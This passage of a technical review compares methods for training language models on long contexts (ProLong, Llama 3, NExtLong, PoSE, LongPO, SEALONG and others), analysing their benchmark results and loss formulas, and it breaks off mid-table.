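The choice of short data made more difference than adding a small amount of synthetic data. When the ProLong researchers replaced UltraChat with Tulu v2, another public instruction set, the average score on long tasks fell from 55.7 to 49.1. With ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, it fell to 45.2, nearly as low as with 50 per cent synthetic data. The results therefore show only that one set of short instructions, UltraChat, was enough, and the researchers had picked it because it did best on these same tasks. They tried adding synthetic data only to UltraChat, so it might still help a model tuned on one of the weaker sets. They also warn that UltraChat may not be the best choice for every model.

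The finished ProLong model is good evidence that the recipe works. It averaged 49.4 on HELMET at 128,000 tokens, against 46.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, though it was trained on only a twentieth as much long-context data. On InfiniteBench's key-value retrieval, it scored 92.8, against 55.0 for Llama 3.1. To bring Llama 3.1 to a similar level, He and colleagues needed synthetic questions about several books, while ProLong reached it without any long instructions.

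ProLong does less well on other tests, such as RULER, where it scored 71.9 and Llama 3.1 scored 81.3. The ProLong researchers consider RULER unreliable because it is too narrow and noisy, and point out that Llama 3.1 70B scores below the 8B version on it. But some of the main evidence for synthetic long instructions consists of RULER scores, so part of the disagreement is about which test to trust.

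ProLong also scored poorly on NoCha, in which a model must judge two contradictory claims about a recent novel and get both right. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and ProLong scored 28.4 per cent on books under 75,000 tokens and between 13 and 20 per cent on longer ones. It still beat Llama 3.1 8B at every length, but training aimed at whole-book reasoning could improve its scores considerably. Pham and colleagues roughly doubled Llama 3.1's score on claims written by human readers by training it on synthetic claims about books.

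### Meta's opposite result

Meta had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta extended its models' context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens at the end of pretraining, then applied its existing instruction tuning, which used only short data. This caused "significant regressions in long-context capabilities". Meta tried different mixtures and found that mixing in 0.1 per cent synthetic long data gave the best balance of performance on long and short tests. It published no scores for these comparisons.

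Earlier versions of Llama 3 generated most of Meta's long-context data. They wrote questions about random 8,000-token chunks, summarised documents chunk by chunk, and wrote more questions from the summaries. For code, Meta removed a file that at least five others in the repository depended on, and the model had to identify the dependent files and write the missing code. The ProLong researchers used much the same method, apart from the code tasks, so the type of synthetic data is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

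Meta and ProLong may have used more similar amounts of long synthetic data than their percentages suggest. ProLong's percentages are shares of tokens, but Meta's 0.1 per cent may be a share of examples, which could be a much larger share of tokens. For instance, if the long examples had 64,000 tokens each and the other conversations had 1,200, 0.1 per cent of the examples would contain about 5 per cent of the tokens. That is between the 3 and 10 per cent shares that brought no overall benefit in ProLong.

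### Why the results conflict

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* offers two possible explanations for why synthetic long data helped other models. Other researchers may have given their models too little pretraining on long texts, so the synthetic data served as additional long-text training. Llama 3.1 was also tuned on a much larger set of short instructions than ProLong, and that much short tuning might weaken a model's long-context ability unless the data includes some long examples.

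The first explanation can't account for Meta's result, since Llama 3.1 had trained on 800 billion tokens in its long-context stage. It also fits poorly with later work by Li and colleagues, who used synthetic long instructions to improve the same model's scores on both RULER and HELMET.

AMD's 3-billion-parameter *Instella* comes closest to a direct test. AMD used ProLong's collection of long texts and the same 40 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then tuned the model on 1 billion tokens, 60 per cent of them synthetic long instructions. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote the questions from passages of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. AMD found that this data "notably improves performance on long-context tasks" and noted that the result contradicts ProLong.

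The Instella result counts against the first explanation, because Instella should have had enough long pretraining if ProLong did. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because Instella is a smaller model that started with a 4,096-token window and so may have learned less from the same text. Instella's developers also give no scores for a version without the synthetic data.

The second explanation has stronger support. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models from the Swiss AI Initiative with a 262,144-token window. After extending the window, the developers tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on about 159 billion tokens in sequences of at most 16,384 tokens. Its RULER score at the full window length fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short inputs stayed about the same. ProLong's tuning used 1 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as much.

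The Apertus developers responded with a second tuning stage at the full 262,144 tokens. Most of its data was still short. About 30 per cent was long image and audio data, and only 1 per cent was long text. The long text came from programs rather than a generator model, and its tasks included counting words, restoring the order of shuffled sections and finding planted facts.

Apertus differs from ProLong in more than the amount of tuning. Most of its tuning data was images, and many of the examples included written-out reasoning. The developers also found that a file conversion used in their evaluations had dropped the position-scaling settings, which made some models look worse than they were. It's unclear whether this affected the RULER scores, but such an error would hurt performance most on long inputs.

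Later training on short examples didn't have the same effect. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model to favour the better of two answers, usually after instruction tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO on short data alone did not harm long-context performance, provided the tuned model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspects this is because DPO involves fewer training steps. In both *Instella* and *Apertus 1.5*, short DPO improved long-context scores. Short data is therefore not harmful in itself, and whether it damages long-context performance may depend on the amount of training.

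### Reasoning traces may be the cause

The content of the short data is another possible explanation, though the ProLong researchers did not propose it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, tuned the same models on two kinds of data, ordinary instructions (Tulu 3) and mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning. They tested the models on needle retrieval at up to 256,000 tokens.

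| 9-billion-parameter HypeNet, 256,000 tokens | Second-hardest needle test | Hardest needle test |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| After ordinary instructions | 78.4 | 86.8 |
| After step-by-step mathematics | 9.4 | 22.8 |

The ordinary instructions improved retrieval considerably, just as the ProLong view predicts. The reasoning data damaged it. Zhou and colleagues explain this through the training signal that reaches the attention scores. If each reasoning step depends only on the step before it, the average signal for two tokens at distance t has an upper limit:

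signal(t) ≤ C × e^(−t/W)

Here C and W are constants, and W sets how quickly the signal fades with distance. Training then adjusts the queries and keys almost entirely for nearby tokens, and they become worse at finding distant ones.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues put the old query and key weights back into the tuned model and changed nothing else. On the hardest test, the score recovered from 22.8 to 42.6, and most of the gain in mathematics remained. On the other test, it recovered only from 9.4 to 19.6. So at least some of the model's long-context ability had survived the tuning, but the altered weights kept the model from using it.

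These are hybrid models, which use full attention in only a few layers and an approximation that needs less compute in the rest. They may be more fragile than ordinary transformers, because so few layers handle distant text. The damage was much smaller in the 5-billion-parameter version, whose score on the hardest test fell from 75.2 to 65.4. Still, the results offer a plausible reason for the conflict. UltraChat consists of ordinary conversations, whereas Meta and the Apertus developers included step-by-step solutions in their tuning data.

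The order of training may also matter. ProLong started from a model that Meta had already tuned heavily on short instructions, then went through long pretraining and a light tuning stage on UltraChat. In Llama 3.1 and Apertus, the heavy short tuning came after the long pretraining, when it could do more damage to the models' long-context ability.

The second explanation is better supported for now, but the Apertus results can't be used to separate the effect of the amount of short data from the effect of its content, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that content can matter a great deal. A direct test would tune one long-context model on increasing amounts of the same short conversations, which none of these studies did.

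### Short examples that come with a text

A middle option between UltraChat and full-length documents is to use short examples whose answers depend on a supplied text. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) compares general instructions alone with mixtures that include a little of this "context-aware" data. Adding the data improved results substantially. A model trained on short context-aware examples scored above 90 per cent on every needle test at 32,000 tokens, well beyond the length of its tuning examples. Training on long examples gave almost perfect scores.

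This supports the ProLong view that the instructions can be short, but casts doubt on the view that general ones are enough. However, needle tests are easy, and the ProLong researchers used a broader set of tasks, on which instruction tuning with UltraChat alone worked well.

Developers have continued to include long examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding tasks of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens to preserve what the model had learned from earlier long-context training. It reports significant gains on long tests and no loss on short ones. People wrote the marking criteria for some of these tasks, so the gains can't be attributed to synthetic data alone.

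*LongSkywork* (2024) reports its best results from a final tuning stage with 20 per cent ordinary instructions and 80 per cent long data. This mixture seems to contradict ProLong even more sharply, but the model had already completed a full round of short tuning. The result therefore shows what worked as an addition to short instructions, not as a replacement for them.

Evidence from ProLong's own base model is still limited. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) starts from that model and accepts the finding that short tuning preserves long-context performance, but its experiments examine how long instructions affect short tasks.

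### The long text is still necessary

Even if the ProLong view is right, it removes only the need for long instructions, and the model still needs long texts for pretraining. In ProLong's continued pretraining, 30 per cent of the data was books, 30 per cent code repositories and 3 per cent textbooks, and the rest was short texts. The long texts came to about 25 billion tokens, nearly all written by people.

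Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that short instructions can't replace long human-written texts. Short instructions alone barely raised their model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens, while a mixture that also contained such texts raised it a lot.

Long texts come mainly from a few kinds of source. Among documents of at least 64,000 tokens in SlimPajama, a large public text collection, the ProLong researchers found 33.2 billion tokens of books, 15.3 billion tokens of web pages and very little else. Code repositories provided another 98.8 billion, but only because the researchers joined all the files in each repository into one document, since individual code files rarely reach that length.

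## The case that no long human-written text is needed

Nearly all the training methods so far use long human-written text, either as the document that a question is about or as material for continued pretraining. Some researchers try to teach long-context behaviour without it. They join short texts, generate puzzles with a program, number the tokens of a short text as though its parts were far apart, or have a model write the documents.

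### Writing the document to fit the question

Most generators start from a document and write a question about it. In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, Wenhao Zhu and colleagues instead start from a good question and answer and have a generator model write the document, a method they call context synthesis. The generator's mistakes then affect only the input, and the answer that the trained model learns to produce is unchanged. The generator also never has to read a long text.

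The question must be one that a model can't answer from memory. Zhu and colleagues first tried Alpaca, a general instruction set, and found it useless because models could answer its questions from memory. They then took 1,600 human-written pairs from the training sets of eight datasets of document questions and summaries, and discarded the documents. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote a replacement document of about 2,000 words, with the facts that lead to the answer and plenty of background detail. A program then joined ten of these documents to make each training input, so most of the input was unrelated to the question.

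The training examples include irrelevant text because of the needle tests in the pilot study. A model tuned on inputs that contained only the needle sentence got worse at finding the needle as the surrounding text grew, presumably because it had never had to search in training. Adding an essay of about 1,000 tokens to each example fixed most of this problem. These were the same essays used in the tests, with new needles, so the models had practised on something very close to the test.

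The main experiment used LongBench. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers about the original documents, as most earlier methods do.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, 64,000-token window | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Short general instructions | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| The same, plus new questions about real documents | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| The same, plus new documents for real questions | 33.4 | 38.6 |

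Training on synthetic documents with human-written questions worked much better than training on human-written documents with synthetic questions. It also matched or beat training on fully human-written data for summaries and questions about one document, but did worse on questions that span several documents. The choice of generator hardly mattered, as an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o-mini.

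Part of the gain may come from learning to give short answers. The 1,600 pairs come from the same datasets that LongBench tests, and LongBench scores question answering by word overlap with reference answers that are often only a name or a date. On HotpotQA, one of the eight, Llama 3.1's score rose from 24.0 to 59.7. Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, because tuning on the same pairs without their documents gave smaller gains.

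The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tests. Scores rose from 91.6 to 96.5 on a needle test with several values to find, and from 71.4 to 76.2 on QuALITY. The QuALITY scores match 15 and 16 correct answers out of 21, so that gain may be a single question.

The method also relies on long human text more than it seems to. People wrote those questions and summaries after reading long documents, which Zhu and colleagues then discarded. Both starting models had also already undergone long-context pretraining. The experiment shows that synthetic documents can replace real ones during instruction tuning, but not that models can do without long human text altogether.

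### Pulling a short text apart

Short texts joined at random give a model little reason to look back. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NExtLong*, create a reason by splitting a text up. Their program cuts a short document into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, searches a pretraining corpus for similar chunks, and inserts them after each original one. A document with chunks A, B and C becomes

A, texts similar to A, B, texts similar to B, C, texts similar to C

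The model then trains to predict every token. A is the most useful text for predicting B, but it is now far back, behind distractor passages that look relevant but aren't. In a 128,000-token example made from three chunks, A and B start about 43,000 tokens apart. The most similar distractors gave the best results, and repeating the original chunks in place of distractors gave the worst.

Gao, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, which has an 8,000-token window, on about 4 billion tokens arranged in this way. The texts were short web pages and machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. The table compares the result with two simpler ways of joining the same material. The first column gives the average score on five kinds of HELMET task and on RULER, at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

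| Llama 3 8B | Average on long tests | Recall | Questions about long documents | Seven short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 18.0 | 10.4 | 63.8 |
| Texts joined at random | 52.9 | 62.3 | 29.0 | 63.7 |
| Related texts joined (Quest) | 55.3 | 69.1 | 33.8 | 64.0 |
| *NExtLong* | 62.6 | 82.6 | 37.3 | 63.8 |

Random joining and a higher RoPE base together produced 80 per cent of the total gain. Most of that came from making the longer window usable, since the original model fails on anything much longer than 8,000 tokens. The *NExtLong* arrangement added nearly 10 points more, with the largest improvement in recall.

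The average score on the seven short tests did not change. The score on one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell by 3.6 points, but it fell by 2.8 points with random joining too, so the distractors are probably not the main cause. None of the tests covers mathematics, code or following instructions.

A version extended to 512,000 tokens averaged 65.8 on the long tests, compared with 60.3 for ProLong, which was trained on real books and code, and 61.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is the best evidence that long human documents are replaceable. However, the models compared had not been instruction-tuned, and the ProLong researchers had found that some abilities appear only after that tuning.

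Gao, Wu and colleagues therefore tuned their model on UltraChat, the same data used to tune ProLong, and tested both on LongBench v2, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Their model scored 30.4 per cent and ProLong scored 27.2, while guessing would score 25. With only 503 questions, the 3-point gap could be due to chance. On the longest texts the gap was wider, 26.9 against 15.7, but the first score is barely above guessing and the second is well below it, so neither model could do much with those texts.

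Later work questions whether a text on a similar subject creates a useful dependence. *EntropyLong* (2025) tests this by finding tokens that the model is uncertain about, retrieving texts that might help, and keeping only those that reduce the uncertainty. *PolicyLong* (2026) repeats the test at several stages of training with the current model, so that the data matches what the model still has difficulty predicting. It then adds distractors similar to the texts that passed. In both methods, the distant text supplies missing information, whereas in *NExtLong* the inserted text serves only as a distractor.

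### Joining short instructions

*Flora* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to instruction tuning, without using a model to generate anything. A program takes short questions and answers from a public collection, strings them together up to 80,000 tokens, and adds a task about the whole string. The model might have to give the answer to the question two places after a given one, answer only the fifth of the questions that were left unanswered, or give the number of the question that a quoted answer belongs to. In the easiest task, the string serves as worked examples for a new question. The correct response always follows from the original pairs, so nobody has to write or check it.

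Tuning on this data raised Llama 3 8B's average on LongBench from 38.9 to 50.7, while two public sets of long instructions raised it to 47.6 and 42.2. As with *NExtLong*, much of the gain came from simple joining. In a smaller experiment, tuning on strings with only the simpler tasks of an earlier method, such as skipping the even-numbered questions, raised the average to 45.5. Adding the four new tasks raised it to 49.1, so about two-thirds of the gain in that experiment didn't depend on them.

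General performance fell more than it did with *NExtLong*. Llama's average on five short tests dropped from 46.4 to 42.4, and its coding score from 61.2 to 53.7. Chen, Tan and colleagues describe the loss as slight, and it was smaller than in the other extended versions of Llama 3 that they tested.

They also tuned QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which gained 3.8 points on LongBench and lost 3.6 on the short tests. They left QwQ's RoPE base unchanged, so a change of base can't explain the loss. The tuning data left out the model's usual thinking mode, which may have contributed. *Flora* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that they had not tried the method on models of 70 billion parameters or more.

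The tasks mostly require keeping track of information. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that padding existing datasets with filler can't produce examples hard enough to teach deep reasoning. *Learning to Learn from Context* raises a related objection to documents written by programs or prompts, which it considers logically simpler and more alike than real ones. It instead uses real documents with altered facts, so that the model can't answer from memory. *Flora*'s version of Llama scored 33.4 on LongBench v2, better than its two rivals' 28.9 and 29.3 but still low, which is consistent with these doubts but doesn't prove them.

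### Puzzles written by a program

Training data can leave out natural language altogether. In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers. Each example for Mistral 7B contained 85 small dictionaries that paired integer keys with integer values, and the model had to find the value of one key and the dictionary it was in. Mistral 7B was trained on 350 of these examples, each about 3,900 tokens long. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this task almost perfectly, so the researchers trained it on 150 harder examples, in which each key was a group of integers and other keys shared some of those integers.

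Training on numbers also improved the models' performance on ordinary text. In one test, the answer to a question is in one of 20 documents, and models tend to miss it when that document is in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5 per cent when the answer was in the tenth document. Both models did better after training on numbers than after training on the document task itself.

General performance hardly changed. Mistral's score stayed at 53.4 on MMLU, and went from 34.7 to 34.3 on GSM8K and from 47.6 to 47.7 on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Three other long-context datasets of about the same size lowered the TriviaQA score by 2 to 6 points, so the small amount of training probably doesn't fully explain the result. Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make things up, which random numbers would avoid because they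 contain no facts.

The gain disappeared when the other 19 documents were also relevant to the question. Training on random numbers doesn't prepare a model to choose between two passages on the same subject, a skill that *NExtLong* trains with its distractors. The inputs were also short by later standards, although a further run with 24,000-token examples helped too.

Since then, developers have used program-made tasks as a small part of larger mixtures, as in *Apertus 1.5*. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes a method that combines a program with a generator. The program finds prominent words and phrases in a section of a long document and collects short snippets that contain them. An older model, which doesn't have to read the whole document, then writes questions about how often certain words occur, or uses the snippets to write a quiz, a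 debate or a dinner-party scene. This generated text is then inserted into the document at random points.

Documents with such insertions made up 16 per cent of the 50 billion tokens used to extend the smaller model's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The model scored higher on RULER with these documents than with the same kind of documents without insertions. But RULER also includes counting tasks, and the developers used it to guide their choices. They ran HELMET only on the finished models, so its scores can't be used to measure what the insertions contributed. The underlying documents were also long scientific PDFs written by people.

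The benefit may not carry over to other models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that adding *Olmo 3*'s long-context mixture to a coding model's own mixture lowered its RULER scores by 2 to 3 points at every length, with everything else unchanged. Most of the mixtures tested gave very similar scores. The experiment tested the whole *Olmo 3* mixture, so it doesn't show whether the inserted tasks caused the drop.

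### Skipping position numbers

RoPE depends only on the position numbers, which don't have to match the real length of the text. *PoSE* uses this. Suppose a model has a window of eight tokens and the target is 32. The program splits an eight-token text at a random point, here after the third token, and adds the same random number, between 0 and 24, to every position in the second part.

| | Ann | hid | the | key | under | the | old | mat |
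|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Skip of 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skip of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

With a skip of 20, the model has to connect "mat" with "Ann" across a distance of 27, although only six tokens lie between them. The split and the skip change with every example, so over many examples the model meets every distance from 1 to 31, while each example takes only as much computation as an eight-token text. The numbering stays continuous within each part, which matters a great deal. *PoSE* reports that when all the positions were scattered at random instead, perplexity on government reports with a 32,000-token target rose above 90, compared with less than 5 for its own method.

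The researchers trained LLaMA 7B for 1,000 steps on 2,048-token texts. At 16,000 tokens, its perplexity on those reports was 4.60, compared with 4.59 for a model trained on texts of that length. The model trained on short texts also found at least 90 per cent of hidden passkeys at up to 32,000 tokens. It lost little on standard short tests, except when the researchers extended its window to 128,000 tokens by plain interpolation. With YaRN, the loss at that length was small.

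What the model never practises is choosing among many tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so if one relevant token scores 8 points higher than all the others in an input of n tokens, its share of the attention is

share = e^8 / (e^8 + n − 1)

That is 59 per cent with 2,048 tokens and 2 per cent with 131,072. A model trained on skipped positions learns to recognise a distance of 100,000 positions, but it has never had to pick out one token from 100,000 others. It also cannot learn to combine facts scattered through a long document, because the training text has no such facts.

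Some of *PoSE*'s results suggest this limit. Training on two neighbouring parts of the source text worked about as well as training on two parts from different places in it, so the training probably adjusts the model to new angles more than it teaches any particular dependence. The best version with a 128,000-token window also had a higher perplexity on public-domain books at 128,000 tokens (11.3) than at 32,000 (9.3), whereas a model that made good use of the extra text should have predicted better with it.

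In *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to instruction tuning and called it SkipAlign. They took conversations of at most 4,096 tokens and skipped positions between turns, so that positions ran up to 100,000. Llama 2 7B then scored 44.1 on LongBench, compared with 41.5 after ordinary tuning on the same conversations. Yi-6B, with a 200,000-token window, improved from 43.7 to 45.3. Others have since used skipped positions in distillation, where one model learns to match another.

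The gains came mostly from questions about a single document. Summarising barely improved for Llama and got slightly worse for Yi, which Wu and colleagues attribute to summaries drawing on information spread through the whole text. Training on unrelated conversations joined into real 50,000-token inputs gave better results than SkipAlign on summaries (27.7 against 26.1) and on questions about several documents (37.0 against 33.8), but a lower average score. Models therefore seem to learn something from inputs that are actually long that they don't learn from position numbers alone.

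Wu and colleagues conclude that long-range dependence matters more than the length of the training text, but one of their comparisons fits poorly with that conclusion. When they put the skip between an instruction and its response, where the dependence is surely strongest, Yi scored 42.4, lower than after ordinary tuning. They attribute the lower score to the skip breaking up the structure of the conversation.

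On short tests, Yi scored slightly higher on MMLU after SkipAlign than after ordinary tuning (61.1 against 60.5), but its scores for reasoning, multilingual questions and code were each about 2 points lower.

### Long documents made of rewrites

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, built long documents for a different purpose, to get more out of a small amount of text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model from scratch on 200 million tokens of web pages. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page up to 32 times. Adding these rewrites as separate short documents lowered the loss on unseen web text from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as having 1.48 times as many real pages would.

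Joining all the rewrites of a page into one "megadoc", usually with the original at the end, helped as much as having 1.64 times as many pages. Splitting the page into pieces and inserting machine-written reasoning between them helped as much as having 1.80 times as many. Both kinds of megadoc helped most on long scientific papers, but they also lowered the loss on documents under 600 tokens.

The long synthetic documents also improved results on short text, which is encouraging for general performance. They provide much weaker evidence about long tasks. The model's window was only 4,096 tokens, and a page with 32 rewrites comes to about 24,000, so the model never processed a whole megadoc at once. Kim and colleagues measured loss and performance on three short question-answering tests, and loss on a long paper can fall because the model predicts better from nearby words.

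Much of the benefit also came from longer training. With megadocs, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, memorising its training data and getting worse at predicting new text. When Kim and colleagues used the training settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still had an advantage, but the advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

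### How much human text remains

Few of these methods do without both long human documents and a model that has already learned from them.

| Method | What it starts from | Window of the starting model, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Context synthesis | Human questions and answers about long documents | 64,000 or 128,000 |
| *NExtLong* | Short web pages and machine-written texts | 8,192 |
| *Flora* | Short questions and answers | 8,192 or 128,000 |
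| Number puzzles (Mistral 7B) | Random numbers | 4,096 |
| *Olmo 3* | Long scientific PDFs | 8,192 |
| *PoSE* | Texts of at least 2,048 tokens | 2,048 |
| SkipAlign | Short conversations, partly machine-written | 4,096 or 200,000 |

The number puzzles need no human text, but they taught Mistral to search inputs that already fit in its context window. *PoSE* extends a very short context window, but its evidence is mostly perplexity and passkey tests, and a model can do well on these yet poorly on long tasks. *NExtLong* comes closest to meeting the strict claim because it started with a short-context model, used no long documents, and beat models trained on them across a broad set of tests. It still needed short human-written web pages and a base model that had learned language from human text.

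Long human-written documents seem replaceable for teaching models to find information in a long input, at least in models of around 8 billion parameters. The evidence is much weaker for reasoning about a whole book, because scores on LongBench v2 are not far above guessing. Developers also still use real books. Yandex, for example, uses a lot of synthetic data but includes publicly available books in the mixture.

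## The case for learning from the model's own short-context answers

A model that gets a question wrong after reading a whole report may get it right when it reads only the relevant page. Developers can then show the model the whole report and train it to give the answer it gave from the page. If this works, long-context training needs neither human annotators nor a stronger generator model, because the model already has the skill and only has to apply it to longer inputs.

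*ACER* already came close to this idea by having a short-context model write answers for its long-window version. Other researchers also train on the model's worse answers, and some keep the model close to its short-context behaviour to protect its general performance.

### Preferring the answer from the passage

The clearest example is the method of Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*. They started with Mistral 7B, which has a 32,000-token window, and a collection of long books, scientific papers and code. The procedure has four steps:

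1. A program takes a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and cuts out a random passage of up to 32,000.
2. The model reads the passage and writes four questions, and the program keeps one at random.
3. The model answers that question twice, once from the passage alone and once from the whole document.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the first answer when it has the whole document in front of it.

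Nobody checks that the model's short-context answer is better than its long-context one. Chen and colleagues assume it usually is, because the passage contains everything the question is about.

The training builds on DPO, which favours the better of two answers. Call the answer from the passage A and the answer from the document B. The loss for one question is

loss = −log σ( β × log[P(A | document) / P₀(A | passage)] − β × log[P(B | document) / P₀(B | passage)] )

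P is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original.

In ordinary DPO, both denominators would use the whole document, so training would keep the model close to the behaviour it is supposed to correct. LongPO's constraint is to use the passage there instead. Suppose the original model gives A a log-probability of −20 from the passage and −30 from the document, and gives B −35 from the passage and −25 from the document. At the start of training, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (−10 − 10) = −2, and the loss is 2.13. Once the model gives both answers the same log-probabilities from the document as the original gave them from the passage, the expression is 0 and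 the loss is 0.69. The loss can fall further if the model favours A even more strongly.

The constraint applies only when the model has the whole document. The loss does not directly control what the trained model does with short inputs, unlike the loss in methods that train an extended model to match the original on short texts.

Chen and colleagues also added ordinary next-token training on the whole example, including the document, so LongPO includes some continued pretraining on human-written text. The 45,000 documents in the first round total between 3 and 6 billion tokens. Without the next-token training, the model learned long tasks more slowly.

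That round extended the window to 128,000 tokens. The resulting model then wrote the data for two more rounds, at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

### Where the gains came from

The table compares LongPO with instruction tuning on the same passage answers and with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The InfiniteBench average covers summaries and two types of questions about books. The RULER average excludes word counting.

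| Mistral 7B | InfiniteBench, three tasks | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | 66.4 |
| Instruction tuning, 128,000 tokens | 30.0 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, 128,000 tokens | 25.6 | 65.6 |
| LongPO, 128,000 tokens | 39.3 | 86.1 |
| LongPO, 512,000 tokens | 41.2 | 86.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.9 and 84.7 on the same tests, after far more long-context training. But the RULER inputs stop at 128,000 tokens, so these scores don't show how well the last model uses its full window.

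General performance also stayed about the same. Mistral's MMLU score was 59.2 before training, 60.0 after the first round and 59.5 after the last, and its scores on four other short tests barely changed. Instruction tuning and ordinary DPO lowered its scores by 10 to 20 points on most short tests.

LongPO's effect is clearer in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. Its score on all 13 RULER tasks fell slightly at 32,000 tokens, from 87.7 to 87.0, but rose from 24.5 to 75.4 at 128,000 tokens. On this test, LongPO helped mainly by making a longer window usable, and it did not improve performance at lengths the model could already handle.

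An independent test supports this reading. In *SoLoPO*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the published LongPO version of Qwen. On LongBench questions within 32,000 tokens, it scored 32.9, below the original model's 34.4. On LongBench v2, which has much longer texts, it scored 33.3, above the original's 29.3.

They also found a loss that the original short tests had not shown. The LongPO version of Qwen scored 32.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, down from 36.9, though its score for following instructions rose from 74.2 to 76.5. The LongPO paper's phrase "fully retains short-context performance" is therefore too strong for Qwen.

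LongPO's advantage over instruction tuning was smaller in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, which tested both on a 32-billion-parameter model that reads documents as page images. LongPO scored 2.1 points higher on the study's average of visual long-document tests but used more than twice as much compute. Most of that lead came from instruction tuning lowering the model's score from 94.2 to 92.5, while LongPO raised it slightly to 94.6. On the study's main test, a corrected set of questions about long documents, instruction tuning did slightly better (57.3 against 56.4).

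A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in that comparison, so the comparison tests LongPO's training method but not self-teaching. Continued pretraining, instruction tuning and LongPO all caused forgetting, so LongPO's constraint was evidently not enough to prevent it. The remedy was to add only part of the weight change, usually a quarter, back to the original model.

The same study objects to how LongPO produces its preferred answers. LongPO generates each one from a single passage and treats the rest of the document as irrelevant, whatever it contains. In the study's alternative, a model extracts evidence from every page, ranks the pages and answers from the highest-ranked ones. When a 24-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers from this method, its visual average rose by 3.2 points, but its score on HELMET's text tasks fell by 4.7.

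### Choosing the answer most like the others

Agreement among several answers is a rough check on quality. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) based SEALONG, the method in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning*, on this check. They had noticed that Llama 3.1 8B often failed on questions it could answer with more attempts. When the model made 128 attempts per question, at least one was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

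SEALONG takes questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and hides those articles among unrelated ones. The model answers each question 32 times, reasoning step by step. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score of an answer y is its average similarity to all N answers:

score(y) = (1/N) × Σ similarity(y, yᵢ)

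The idea is that correct attempts tend to use the same facts and reach the same conclusion, while mistakes differ from one another. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and a random low-scoring answer the rejected one. The method doesn't use MuSiQue's reference answers.

Choosing the most typical answer worked better than asking the model to grade its own answers. With 16 attempts per MuSiQue question, Llama's most typical answers were right 56.0 per cent of the time, and the answers it picked by self-grading 51.5 per cent. A single attempt without random sampling was right 49.5 per cent of the time.

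Training on about 2,000 examples raised Llama's average on five question-answering tasks from 50.8 to 55.0. Much of the gain came from MuSiQue itself, but the other four tasks still improved by 3 points on average. The average on six short tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, stayed at 69.6. About 1,000 examples gave most of the benefit, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that training brought out an ability the model already had. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. These inputs fit well within Llama's context window, so the method did not have to extend it.

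### Separating the two lessons

LongPO teaches two things at once, which answer is better and how to find the relevant text. Sun and colleagues separate them. Their method, SoLoPO, teaches the preference between two answers using only a short input of about 1,100 tokens. It then adds a penalty if the better answer becomes more or less likely when the same facts are surrounded by irrelevant text:

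penalty = α × | β log P(A | short input) − β log P(A | long input) |

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. Because the model never processes the worse answer with the long input, training took about half as long as ordinary DPO at 9,000 tokens.

The method is only partly self-taught. The model wrote 32 answers to each MuSiQue question, but Sun and colleagues used the dataset's reference answers to choose a right one and a wrong one. This avoids LongPO's unchecked assumption but requires questions with known answers.

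| Qwen2.5 7B | LongBench questions | RULER questions | Five short tests |
|---|---|---|---|
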